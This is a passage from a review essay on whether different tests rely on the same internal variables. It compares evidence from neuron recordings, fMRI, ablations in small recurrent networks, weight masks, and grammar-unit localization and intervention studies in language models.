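A downstream area that adds up all three neurons receives the same signal after either kind of error, while one that takes the difference between B and C receives a signal that depends on which task the error was in. A classifier trained only on Stroop errors would give weight to A and B, and would respond to digit errors at half strength because only A is active in both. The two error tests have unit sets {A, B} and {A, C}, with a shared fraction of 1/2 and a Jaccard index of 1/3. Counting shared neurons would suggest that the tests are partly alike, but would not show that the group carries one fully general signal (the sum) and one fully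 specific signal (the difference).

Both kinds of signal could be useful to a brain. *Cognitive Control*, a review of the field, points out that a general signal could raise attention or effort in any situation, while a specific one could guide a faster and better-targeted correction. A person who knows only that something went wrong can't tell whether to ignore the word or the position.

Fu and colleagues also describe the population's representation of conflict as compositional. This means, roughly, that when a trial has two kinds of conflict, such as when both the position and the neighbours of a digit mislead, its pattern combines the patterns for each kind alone. A test with two kinds of conflict could then share part of its pattern with one test and part with another.

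Other recordings from inside the skull show less sharing between tasks. Xiao, Chou and colleagues report in *Cross-task specificity and within-task invariance of cognitive control processes* that conflict signals generalized across conditions of the same task but not from one task to another. They conclude that the signals reflect particular combinations of stimuli and required responses. According to *Cognitive Control*, they used three conflict tasks and recorded intracranial EEG. This method measures the summed electrical activity of many neurons near each contact, so it could miss a minority of neurons that respond to conflict in every task. Another possible explanation is that error signals generalize more readily than conflict signals, since the similarity Fu described to Caltech concerned errors.

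Two tasks can also appear to share a conflict signal because of differences in reaction time. People take longer on trials with conflict, and *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects on EEG* points out that activity in the medial frontal cortex rises with reaction time. A unit that stays active until the person responds would therefore look like a conflict unit in every task where conflict slows people down. Researchers need to match trials for reaction time, or remove its effect statistically, before concluding that two tasks share a conflict signal.

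### What a voxel can hide

If neurons A, B and C all sit in one voxel, its total activity rises by 8 after either kind of error, so the voxel is in the unit set for both tests. If the voxel contains only B and C, the total still rises by 4 after either kind, and the voxel still counts as shared, although neither neuron responds to both tasks. Real voxels contain far more neurons. Human cortex has on the order of tens of thousands per cubic millimetre, so each voxel in the study by Scholz and colleagues would contain about a hundred thousand, and each of Mitchell's a million or more. Shared voxels therefore show that two tasks use tissue in the same place, but not whether they use the same neurons.

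Pooling can also hide activity. Fu, Sajad and colleagues describe some neurons that fire more after errors and others that fire less. In one human study, those that fired less made up 40% of error neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area, an upper part of the medial frontal cortex, and 26% in the middle cingulate cortex below it. If every error neuron changed its firing by the same amount, the net rise from 100 of them would equal the rise from 20 neurons in the upper area and 48 in the lower one. The fMRI signal is not a simple sum of spikes, so the real cancellation may be smaller. Still, a region could contain many neurons that matter to a task and show little change in its average activity.

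fMRI also loses information about timing. The electrical response to an error peaks after about 100 milliseconds in the upper area and about 130 in the lower one, which Fu, Sajad and colleagues take as a sign that the upper area detects the error and passes it on. An fMRI scanner typically takes one picture of the brain every two seconds, which is far too slow to show that order. Two tests could therefore use the same voxels at different stages and look identical.

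Looking at patterns across voxels recovers some of what averaging loses. Tamber-Rosenau, Newton and Marois (2024), in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*, applied this to regions that are active in many different tasks, which neuroscientists often describe as domain-general. They used three pairs of tasks:

- choosing between responses, and holding a response back
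- remembering where an object was, and remembering its shape
- pressing buttons in response to faces, and speaking in response to sounds

For each pair, they found regions active in both tasks and subtracted the region's average activity. They then trained a classifier to tell from the remaining pattern which task a person was doing. In every such region, it succeeded for at least one of the three pairs. The multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions active in many difficult tasks, consisted largely of specialized voxels close together. Their arrangement can vary between people, so averaging across people would hide it. However, a classifier can succeed even if only some voxels prefer one of the tasks, so other voxels in the same region may still serve both.

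### Whether the region is needed

A brain region can also respond during a test without influencing the person's answer. The belief region might become active because it computes what the character thinks, or because it receives the answer from elsewhere and does nothing that affects what the person says. Researchers need to disrupt the region to find out which explanation is right.

This kind of evidence is scarce and imprecise in people. Patients with damage near the right temporo-parietal junction often neglect their left side, which suggests that attention depends on something there. But a single stroke can damage both of two regions whose centres are 6 to 10 mm apart, and the patient might then do badly on attention and on beliefs even if the tasks had no neurons in common. A proper cross-ablation would have to disrupt each region while sparing the other. Fu, Sajad and colleagues cite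 studies of lesions and electrical stimulation that support a role for the medial frontal cortex in monitoring errors. Neither method can single out the neurons that signal errors in the Stroop task but not in the digit task.

Drugs are another form of intervention. The common painkiller acetaminophen also reduces the hurt of social rejection, and the brain's own opioids play a part in both kinds of pain. These findings could be causal evidence for a shared mechanism, but Woo and colleagues argue that opioids respond to many kinds of stress and unpleasant events, and that acetaminophen may act through a non-specific pathway such as serotonin. A drug with such broad effects on the brain can lower both pain scores for separate reasons, like zeroing the neuron that carried both grammatical number and formality.

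## Small networks trained on tasks whose variables are known

Small artificial networks are useful for checking whether comparing units correctly shows if two tasks rely on the same variable. Researchers write the tasks themselves, so they know which operations any two tasks share, and they can record every unit and disable any group of units. Brain researchers seldom know for certain which steps two tasks have in common, and they can rarely disable the units behind one task without affecting anything else.

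In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a single network on 20 tasks, most of them modelled on experiments with animals. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that its 256 units pass activity to one another at every time step, so it can hold information after the input has gone. Stimuli arrived through two rings of input units. Each ring represented a direction around a circle, like the direction of a movement or a hue on a colour wheel. Another input signalled when to respond, and a separate input unit for each task selected the task. The network responded by indicating a direction on an output ring. The tasks included:

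- Go: respond in the direction of the stimulus
- Anti: respond in the opposite direction
- Decision: compare two stimuli on one ring and respond towards the stronger
- Context decision: do the same with stimuli on both rings, ignoring one of the rings

Most of these tasks also had a delayed version that required memory. Delayed Anti, for example, combines the reversal in Anti with the memory requirement in Delayed Go.

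### Grouping units by task variance

A contrast localizer compares two conditions, but each of these tasks had many, so Yang and colleagues scored units by *task variance* instead. For each task, they ran the network without noise on many stimuli, computed the variance of each unit's activity across stimuli at each moment, and averaged that variance over time.

Suppose that at one moment in the Go task a unit has activities of 0, 2, 4 and 2 for four stimulus directions. The mean is 2 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. A unit with an activity of 3 for all four directions has a variance of 0, even though it is more active on average. Task variance can therefore be used to find units that carry information about the stimulus or the response, however they encode it. It misses units that only encode which task the network is doing, and the network may depend heavily on such units.

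Each unit then has a profile of 20 numbers, one per task. Yang and colleagues divided each profile by its largest number, so that strongly and weakly active units could be compared, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group units with similar profiles. The algorithm had no information about which tasks shared an operation. (Han and colleagues later did the reverse in language models, grouping tests by the neurons they share.)

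The algorithm found about 15 clusters, and many of them matched operations rather than individual tasks. The activity of one cluster varied mainly in the Anti tasks. Two others varied in decisions, one for each stimulus ring. Another varied in decisions whether the stimuli were simultaneous or separated by a delay, which suggests that the network compares them in much the same way in both cases.

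Yang and colleagues disabled each cluster in turn by setting its outgoing connections to zero, then measured the network's performance on all the tasks. The clearest result came from the two context decision tasks, where some units varied only when the first ring mattered, some only when the second did, and some equally in both. Disabling the units for the first ring made the network fail the context task that used that ring but did not impair the other decision tasks. Disabling the shared units impaired every decision task. The network seems to use separate units to select the relevant stimuli and shared units to compare them, so the two tests only partly measure the same thing.

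For any pair of tasks, *fractional task variance* shows how a unit divides its activity between them:

FTV = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit with a variance of 4 in task A and 1 in task B scores 3/5 = 0.6. A unit that varies only in A scores 1, and one that varies only in B scores −1. A histogram of all units' scores shows the whole relationship between two tasks without an arbitrary cut-off for which units belong to a set. For Anti and the decision task, the histogram had a peak at each end and few units in between. For the decision task and its delayed version, it was lopsided because no units varied in the decision task without also varying in the delayed one, as one would expect if the delayed task is the decision task plus memory.

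Several later studies used the method but disabled clusters in different ways. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) cut only the connections from a cluster to the classifiers that produce the answers, so the cluster could still influence the answers through other units. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* used units that send pulses, as real neurons do, and also tested what the network could do with only one cluster active. In that study, a cluster's role in the same task could differ considerably between the two kinds of input. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* silenced shared and specialized clusters separately in networks trained on five economic-choice tasks.

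### The same tasks can give different clusters

Yang and colleagues also trained 256 networks with different designs on the same 20 tasks. The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the full range the algorithm allowed. It depended mostly on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. More than 80% of networks with softplus or ReLU, two functions without an upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with functions that level off, such as tanh, had only two. A researcher could therefore conclude that two tasks use separate units in one network and the same units in another, even though all the networks in this comparison had learned the tasks.

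The separation between the units behind two tests can depend on how the network learned the tests, including their order, as well as on what the tests require. Yang and colleagues trained most of their networks on all the tasks mixed together. When they instead taught a smaller set of tasks one after another, using a technique that protects connections important to earlier tasks, most units varied about equally in the two context decision tasks. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks looked more like this than like the three groups in the original network.

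### Shared dynamics

Disabling a cluster can show that several tasks depend on it, but not what it does for them. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and studied how the networks' activity changes over time.

A network's activity at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. While the inputs stay constant, this point moves and may settle at a *fixed point*, where the activity stops changing. A network can store which of two categories a stimulus belonged to by settling at one of two fixed points. It can store any direction around a circle by using a ring of fixed points, where the position on the ring corresponds to the direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such recurring patterns *dynamical motifs*.

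Two tasks that required remembering a category shared one pair of fixed points, while several tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring of fixed points. The stored variable differs between these two groups, although all of the tasks could pass for tests of "memory". Unit clusters also separated the groups, but the fixed points show what is stored in each group as well.

Two rings in the same network might look alike without being the same ring. To check this, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the inputs from those of one task to those of the other:

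input = (1 − α) × input for task A + α × input for task B

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. For the memory versions of Go and Anti, the ring moved smoothly and never disappeared, so the tasks share it. For a delayed Anti task and a version of Go that requires an immediate response, the fixed point that governed the response to the stimulus jumped partway through. This suggests that the two tasks use separate mechanisms but doesn't prove it, because a different route between the two inputs might have avoided the jump.

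The fixed points also explain why disabling a cluster impairs some tasks together. During the delay before a response, the ring lies in a part of activity space that does not affect the outputs. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into a part that does. Disabling one cluster prevented this rotation. The network's activity while the stimulus was present hardly changed, but performance fell on the tasks with a delayed response. The damage was to the step that turns the memory into a response. Cross-ablation alone would have shown only that these tests depend on the same units, and a researcher might have concluded from this that they share a memory.

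If tasks share an operation, learning it for one should help with another. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by training networks on some tasks and then adding the memory version of Anti. They trained only the connections from the new task's input unit, leaving the connections between recurrent units unchanged. Networks that already knew delayed Anti and the memory version of Go learned the new task about as well and as fast as networks that knew all the other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction learned more slowly and varied more. These networks reused the existing memory ring but had to form a new fixed point for the reversal. Such transfer is stronger evidence for a shared operation than overlapping units, because it shows that the network can use what it learned for one task to do another.

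Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, which suggests that small networks don't share motifs only because they have few units.

### Separate tasks in shared units

Driscoll and colleagues also found clusters in tanh networks, but these did not line up with individual units. Suppose unit 1 varies only in task A and unit 2 only in task B, each with a variance of 4. If two new units instead carry their sum and difference, each divided by √2, both have a variance of 2 in each task and an FTV of 0, so they look completely shared. But adding the new units' activities still recovers the signal for task A, and subtracting them recovers the signal for task B.

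Driscoll and colleagues suggest that networks keep interfering operations apart whether or not their units can take negative values, and that using separate units to do this is efficient when the values can't be negative. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found that a version of tanh that is never negative also gave few clusters.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested the idea by ablation. They trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of Yang's tasks and tried to separate Anti from the decision task. In the softplus network, 74% of units were specialized for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. They then searched for combinations of units that were sufficient for each task, set those combinations to zero while the network ran, and measured how much performance fell.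 Their score is high when ablating each task's combination impairs that task and spares the other.

| What they ablated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, assigned by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activity space | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more flexible linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, no selective damage remained once Saha and colleagues counted the harm to the other task. Searching for a better way to divide up the units raised the score only to 0.08. Ablating directions did separate the tasks, though less cleanly than in the softplus network. Shared units therefore don't show that two tasks share a variable, at least in networks of this kind.

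The search was designed to find a separation, so it might find one between any two tasks. Saha and colleagues measured the damage on held-out data and report control experiments that count against this. A harder test would use two tasks known to share an operation, which a good method should not be able to separate completely. Anti and the decision task involve different operations on the stimulus, though both end with a response on the same output ring. Saha and colleagues also report similar separations in vision and language models, but there they tested whether the directions grouped similar items together, not whether ablating them changed the model's behaviour.

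### The same operation in separate weights

Conversely, a network can perform one operation in two separate places. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for this in the weights, the strengths of individual connections. They regard weights as the parts that compute and units as wires that carry information, because two operations can pass through the same unit while using different connections.

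Their method learns a *mask*, which marks every weight as kept or removed:

1. Train the network on the full problem, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Run the network on only one part of the problem, such as addition. Each time, keep or remove weights at random according to their probabilities.
4. Raise the probability for weights whose removal increases the error. A constant penalty lowers the probability for all weights, so those that aren't needed fall towards zero.
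5. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5.

The mask can only keep or remove weights, because rescaling them might teach the network something new. If the penalty is too small, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and the overlap between tasks looks larger than it is, but too large a penalty removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raised the penalty until performance began to fall, then reduced it slightly.

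In their main test of reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate input and output units but used the same operation and range of numbers, so a single adder could have computed both. The researchers found a mask for each sum that kept the weights it needed. They then removed the weights that one sum needed and tested the network on both sums.

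| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would give 1%. A feedforward network passes information through its layers once, while an LSTM is recurrent. The networks had learned addition twice. The need to compute both sums at once doesn't explain this, because the result was almost the same when the LSTM received the two pairs one after the other.

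The two sums must use different input and output weights, which could explain some of the separation. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, removing weights only from the layers in between. In the LSTM, removing the weights for one sum still left the other at 97% or 99%. In the feedforward network, it left the other at only 62% or 63%, so the separation was less complete.

To check that the method can also detect sharing, the researchers edited a trained network so that its middle layers could not distinguish between the two pairs. This forced both sums through the same weights, and their masks overlapped almost perfectly. In a separate experiment on image recognition, two masks learned for the same target had an average Jaccard index of 93%. This comparison serves the same purpose as split-half overlap, and it suggests that noise in the method doesn't explain the low overlap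 between the sums.

When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for one sum from the middle layers but left the input and output layers intact, accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums. This result is still unexplained, but the network apparently contained other subnetworks that could do the same addition. A mask may therefore identify one set of weights that is sufficient for a task while missing others.

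Whether a + b and c + d are "the same variable" depends on the question. They are different numbers, and the network can get one right and the other wrong. Damage to the computation of one does not affect the other, and further training on one might not improve the other. But both are sums, computed by the same rule. Separate units or weights show that the network can pass one test and fail the other, but not that it computes different kinds of quantity for them, such as a sum for one and something else for the other.

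In a companion experiment, the network either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. In the LSTM, removing the weights for addition reduced accuracy on multiplication to 6%, and removing the weights for multiplication reduced accuracy on addition to 1%. These two different operations depended on each other's weights far more than the two identical operations in the other experiment did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same operation.

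To use one adder for both a + b and c + d, a network would have to convert c and d into the format it uses for a and b, and then send the result to a different place. Csordás and colleagues suspect that this routing is harder to learn than a second adder. This may explain why Driscoll and colleagues found so much reuse. Their tasks all used the same stimulus inputs and outputs, so activity from different tasks could easily reach the same ring. The network that Yang and colleagues trained also fits this explanation. It had separate units for decisions about each input ring, although the comparison was the same, and shared units closer to the common output.

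Spare capacity also seems to affect how much a network reuses. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then taught it the same task repeatedly with the pixels shuffled in a new way each time. Only the first layer needed to change, since it could undo the shuffling. But the tasks shared less than 20% of the weights while the network had free ones, and sharing rose only when those ran out. When the researchers biased each new mask (the selection of weights a task uses) at the start toward weights already in use, the later layers shared much more, which shows that the network could reuse what it had learned even though ordinary training did not lead it to.

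## Kinds of grammatical rule in language models

Researchers usually don't know in advance which operations two tests of a language model share. Grammar tests come closest to an exception, because linguists have long sorted grammatical rules into families and some benchmarks follow that sorting. BLiMP (Warstadt et al., 2020) has 67 tests in 12 categories. Each test consists of 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. If a model uses the same operations for all the rules in a family, the tests of those rules should depend on the same units.

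Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for such families in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Three categories stood out, all of them kinds of agreement:

- determiner-noun agreement, as in "She cleaned this table" against "She cleaned this tables"
- subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys are lost" against "The keys is lost"
- anaphor agreement, which concerns words such as "herself", as in "The girls saw themselves" against "The girls saw herself"

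### Finding the units for each test

The researchers used the contrast localizer described earlier and kept the 1% of units with the highest t-values for each test. The units were positions in the *residual stream*, the running total of activity that every layer reads and adds to. The Gemma model has 34 layers of 2,560 units, so each of its sets contains 870. Two random sets of that size would share about nine units.

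The split-half overlaps given earlier show that the sets were stable. Even when the researchers split each test into five parts of 200 pairs, the units common to all five sets made up 21% to 84% of a set.

To see whether the units mattered, the researchers found them using half of the pairs, set those units to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on the other half. They repeated this at three cut-offs.

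| Share of units set to zero | Accuracy lost, the test's own units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 1% | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |

At 5%, the loss from random units was almost as large as the loss from the chosen ones, so only the two stricter cut-offs give much evidence about the role of particular units. Losses also varied widely between models. At the 1% cut-off, Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, four other models lost between 3.9 and 5.5, and DeepSeek lost 0.8, which is less than the average loss from random units.

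The researchers also tried setting the units to an average instead of zero. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points, against 5.8 for random units, a much smaller gap than when they set the units to zero. But they used one average over all units in all layers rather than each unit's own average. In five of the models that average was almost zero, so the check nearly repeated the original experiment.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how stable a test's set of units is and how much ablating those units lowers performance on the test (r = 0.16). A localizer can apparently find the same units every time even if they aren't especially important.

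### Which tests share units

Across all 2,211 pairs of tests, overlap ranged from 0.05% to 86%. The two tests with the highest overlap both concern determiner-noun agreement. In one, the sentences in each pair differ in the noun ("this table" and "this tables"), and in the other they differ in the determiner ("this table" and "these table"). Tests in the same category overlapped most in the agreement categories, which also overlapped more with each other than with the other grammatical categories.

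| Kind of agreement | Number of tests | Overlap within the kind | Overlap with other kinds of agreement | Overlap with other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 8 | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject-verb | 6 | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor | 2 | 23% | 15% | 6% |

There are only two anaphor tests, one for number and one for gender, so the 23% is the overlap between a single pair of tests, averaged over the models. Subject-verb agreement overlaps with other kinds of agreement as much as these two tests overlap with each other.

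Most of the other categories were weaker. Tests of ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in) overlapped with each other by 14% and with tests from other categories by 5%. In two categories, the tests overlapped less with each other than with tests from other categories. Tests of quantifiers, words such as "every" and "at least", overlapped with each other by 2.1% and with other tests by 3.0%. For irregular forms, such as "broken" and "broke", the figures were 4.3% and 5.7%. Noise can't explain this, because each of these tests had a split-half overlap of at least 63%. Linguists' reasons for grouping two rules together evidently need not match anything the model does.

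No unit in any model belonged to the sets for all 67 tests. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, belonged to 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose grammar units, and that different phenomena generally use different units, with agreement as an exception. The result holds at all three cut-offs, although at 5% the overlap rises for nearly every category.

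### Shared sentences and shared surprise

Besides testing the same grammatical rule, the eight determiner-noun tests all use the same kind of sentence, with or without an adjective and with regular or irregular plurals, and a program generated them all from templates. An overlap of 69% between such tests is close to what two halves of one test might give. The researchers' control with randomly labelled sentences shows that a shared template alone doesn't lead to the same units, but not what happens when two tests share both a template and a kind of error.

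Comparing BLiMP with tests by other people is a better check. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used three other benchmarks to find subject-verb units and compared these with the ones they found using BLiMP. The overlap averaged 18% for SyntaxGym, 10% for sentences from Gulordava and colleagues, and 6% for sentences from Linzen and colleagues. All three are above the 1% expected by chance, and the researchers present this as evidence that the units generalize. But BLiMP's subject-verb tests overlapped by 40% with each other and by 7% with BLiMP tests unrelated to agreement. The Linzen sentences therefore shared about as many units with BLiMP's subject-verb tests as the unrelated BLiMP tests did, even though they test the same rule.

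Small samples probably explain the Gulordava figure, since that set has only 40 pairs and its two halves overlapped by just 2%. They don't explain the Linzen figure, because that set's two halves overlapped by 59%. Sentence length may partly explain it, since the method reads activity at the last word, and in a longer sentence the verb can be far from the end.

Units for different kinds of agreement could also overlap because they respond to changes in words. To measure this, the researchers replaced a noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the result was still grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. The researchers describe this as somewhat lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement and conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

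That conclusion seems too strong. The 13.3% overlap is nearly as high as the 15% between anaphor agreement and the other kinds of agreement, and about twice the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. A randomly chosen noun usually makes a sentence less plausible, and so does an agreement error, so some of the shared units may respond to any word that doesn't fit. If the right baseline is 13.3% rather than chance, the overlap between different kinds of agreement test exceeds the baseline by 2 to 10 percentage points instead of 14 to 22.

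A contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences finds units that respond to a mismatch, or to something that follows from one. It can miss units that represent number itself. For example, a unit might have an activity of 4 whenever the subject is plural and 1 whenever it is singular. If half of the items have plural subjects, its average activity is 2.5 in both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences. Its t-value is then zero, so it can't be selected, even though it carries the subject's number. Two kinds of agreement could therefore share the selected units while representing number separately, or represent number in the same units while sharing none of the selected ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

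The units for different tests also lie in different parts of the model. In a separate search, the researchers looked at the outputs of attention heads and of *MLP blocks*, the parts of each layer that process the information at each word separately. The units for agreement were mostly in MLP blocks, while those for several long-distance rules were mostly in attention. Units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement clustered in the last layers, and sets from the same few layers overlap more by chance. The comparison with other phenomena only partly corrects for this, because many of those phenomena relied on units in early layers.

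### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Russian benchmark of 45 tests and a Chinese one of 38, using only Gemma because it handles both languages. The sets of units were again stable, with an average split-half overlap of 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese. In Russian, tests of anaphor agreement overlapped with each other by 46%, and tests of agreement within noun phrases by 39%. Tests of agreement between subject and predicate overlapped with each other by only 21%, slightly less than they did with tests of other kinds of agreement.

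The researchers report that different kinds of agreement share units in all three languages. The support for this is uneven:

| Language | Overlap between kinds of agreement | Overlap between agreement and other phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| English (seven models) | 15% to 23% | 6% to 8% |
| Russian (Gemma) | 22% to 26% | 16% to 19% |
| Chinese (Gemma) | 0.5% to 2.5% | 1.2% to 2.1% |

Russian tests share many units regardless of what they test, so agreement stands out less than in English. In Chinese, different kinds of agreement share barely more units than expected by chance, although the tests of number agreement in pronouns overlap with each other by 32%.

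A difference between Chinese and English may explain this. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, and the benchmark's main kind of agreement concerns classifiers, words that go between a number and a noun and depend on properties of the object, such as its shape. Choosing a classifier requires knowing about the object, unlike matching two plurals. "Agreement" might be the wrong name for the category that these English tests share.

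Units overlapped less across languages than within them. The units for Russian agreement overlapped with those for English agreement by 10% on average, and the Chinese units by 2%. The researchers then used a benchmark of subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages to test whether similar languages share more units. The overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete records of their grammar, the overlap between two languages had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the similarity of their grammars, over 1,586 pairs.

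All the test items here concern the same rule, so the differences can't come from comparing different kinds of grammar. But languages with similar grammars often also share words, an alphabet and ancestors, and some have far more training text than others. Gemma's sets for two such languages could overlap for any of these reasons. Each language also appears in dozens of pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance is hard to interpret.

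In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) removed some of these complications by training their own models. Each model learned English and one of 15 other languages, eight of which use the Latin alphabet. The researchers used 64 million sentences per language and filtered out sentences that mixed the two. The overlap of the neurons for English grammar again depended on how close the other language was to English, especially when the model had trained longer on that language before seeing any English. The amount of text can't explain this, but shared vocabulary still might.

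### Units that respond and units that matter

In the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the only evidence that the units they found influence the model's judgments comes from ablations, which compare disabling a test's own units with disabling random ones. The study doesn't include a cross-ablation, such as disabling the subject-verb units and measuring the damage to determiner-noun agreement. The researchers acknowledge that the importance of the shared agreement units still needs causal tests.

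In an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) identified a different set of units that can be compared with a test's own. They used a localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve invented words, and selected the units that were most active for the sentences. Then they set these units to zero and tested ten models. On BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, disabling the top 1% of units reduced average accuracy from 83% to 59%, while disabling random units reduced it only to 81%. Disabling just the top 0.125% reduced it to 72%. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral repeated "fool" with its language units disabled, but gave the usual ending with a random 1% disabled.

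Two of these models, GPT2-XL and Mistral, also appear in the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, cut-off and kind of ablation. In GPT2-XL, disabling the language units lowered the score by 8.5 points, while disabling the units for each particular test lowered it by an average of 4.1. In Mistral the figures were 21.6 and 12.7. The language units, which were found with a contrast that contains no grammatical errors, therefore matter more for detecting an error than the units that respond most to it.

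Ablating the language units doesn't show that they are a grammar mechanism. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them can't understand its input and so can't do any task posed in words. An ablation that harms performance on every test gives little evidence about which tests measure the same variable. People with damage to the brain's language areas, however, can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others think. Testing whether language models separate grammar from reasoning in a similar way requires contrasts that leave the model able to read.

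AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other abilities. For demanding reasoning, they compared sums with numbers between 100 and 200 to sums with numbers up to 20. For theory of mind, they used the stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs that brain-imaging studies use. They report specialized units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four.

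Even these positive cases are mixed. If the arithmetic contrast finds units for demanding problems, disabling them should do the most harm on the hardest questions. In Phi-3.5, one of the three positive models, disabling the units lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 14 points on the easiest questions and by 5 on the hardest. This does not match the prediction, although accuracy on the hardest questions was already close to chance and so had less room to fall.

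Jamaa and colleagues extended the work to models with up to 90 billion parameters and found that disabling the top units hurt performance no more than disabling random ones. They tested theory of mind with 231, 686 and 642 questions from three benchmarks, and mathematics with 4,914 text questions and about 2,000 that included images. They drew the random units 15 times for each model, so a lucky draw is unlikely to explain the result. Disabling the arithmetic units even hurt theory of mind more than disabling the belief units did, which suggests that the localizers had not separated the two abilities.

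Their comparison with the lowest-ranked units is weaker evidence. Jamaa and colleagues rank units by signed t-value, so the lowest-ranked units are those that respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, while units that respond about equally to both are in the middle. They treat the lowest-ranked units as the least involved in the task, and were surprised that disabling them harmed mathematics more than disabling the top ones. But there is no reason to think that units that respond more to easy sums are irrelevant to mathematics.

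Jamaa and colleagues also had the models write the letter of the answer they chose, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared the probabilities of the candidate answers. A model that can no longer follow this instruction fails every test, regardless of which other abilities it has lost, so the new format may have made damage to specific abilities harder to detect.

### Swapping a variable between constructions

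A stricter way to check whether two tests measure the same variable is to find the variable in one kind of sentence and change its value in another. If the model's answer changes as predicted, this suggests that the model uses the same variable for both kinds of sentence, not just the same units.

Researchers have done this with *filler-gap dependencies*. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is the person the teacher liked. It is the filler, and it belongs to an empty place after "liked", the gap. A full stop can follow. In "The man knows that the teacher liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "her". The same relationship occurs in many constructions that look different:

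- questions ("Who did the girl choose?")
- clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared.")
- topicalization ("Actually, the kid the guest hated.")

The internal variable would be whether a filler is still waiting for its gap. To find it, researchers use *distributed alignment search*, which *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes as learning a rotation of the activity space to identify a direction. With a single direction, it works like this:

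1. Run the model on a pair of sentences that differ only in the variable, and record the activity at one word and one layer.
2. Give each unit a weight. The weighted sum of activity is the supposed value of the variable.
3. In the "that" sentence, replace this value with the one from the "who" sentence and leave the rest of the activity alone.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to predict a full stop, and repeat with many pairs.
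5. Keep the weights fixed and make the same swap in sentences of another construction.

If the weights w have a total length of 1, the swap in step 3 is

new activity = old activity + (value in the other sentence − old value) × w

For example, if two units have weights of 0.6 and 0.8, activities of 0 and 5 in the "that" sentence give a value of 4, and activities of 10 and 5 in the "who" sentence give a value of 10. To raise the value in the "that" sentence from 4 to 10, the swap adds 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 to the first unit and 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 to the second, so their activities become 3.6 and 9.8. The combination at right angles to the value (0.8 times the first unit minus 0.6 times the second) stays at −3. Replacing the two activities with those from the "who" sentence would have changed both combinations. The method can therefore distinguish two tests that use the same units but different directions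 over them.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied this method to seven filler-gap constructions. They learned a direction from one construction and tested it on the others. They also learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. They repeated this at every layer and at each word from the filler onwards. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, they found evidence that all seven share a representation.

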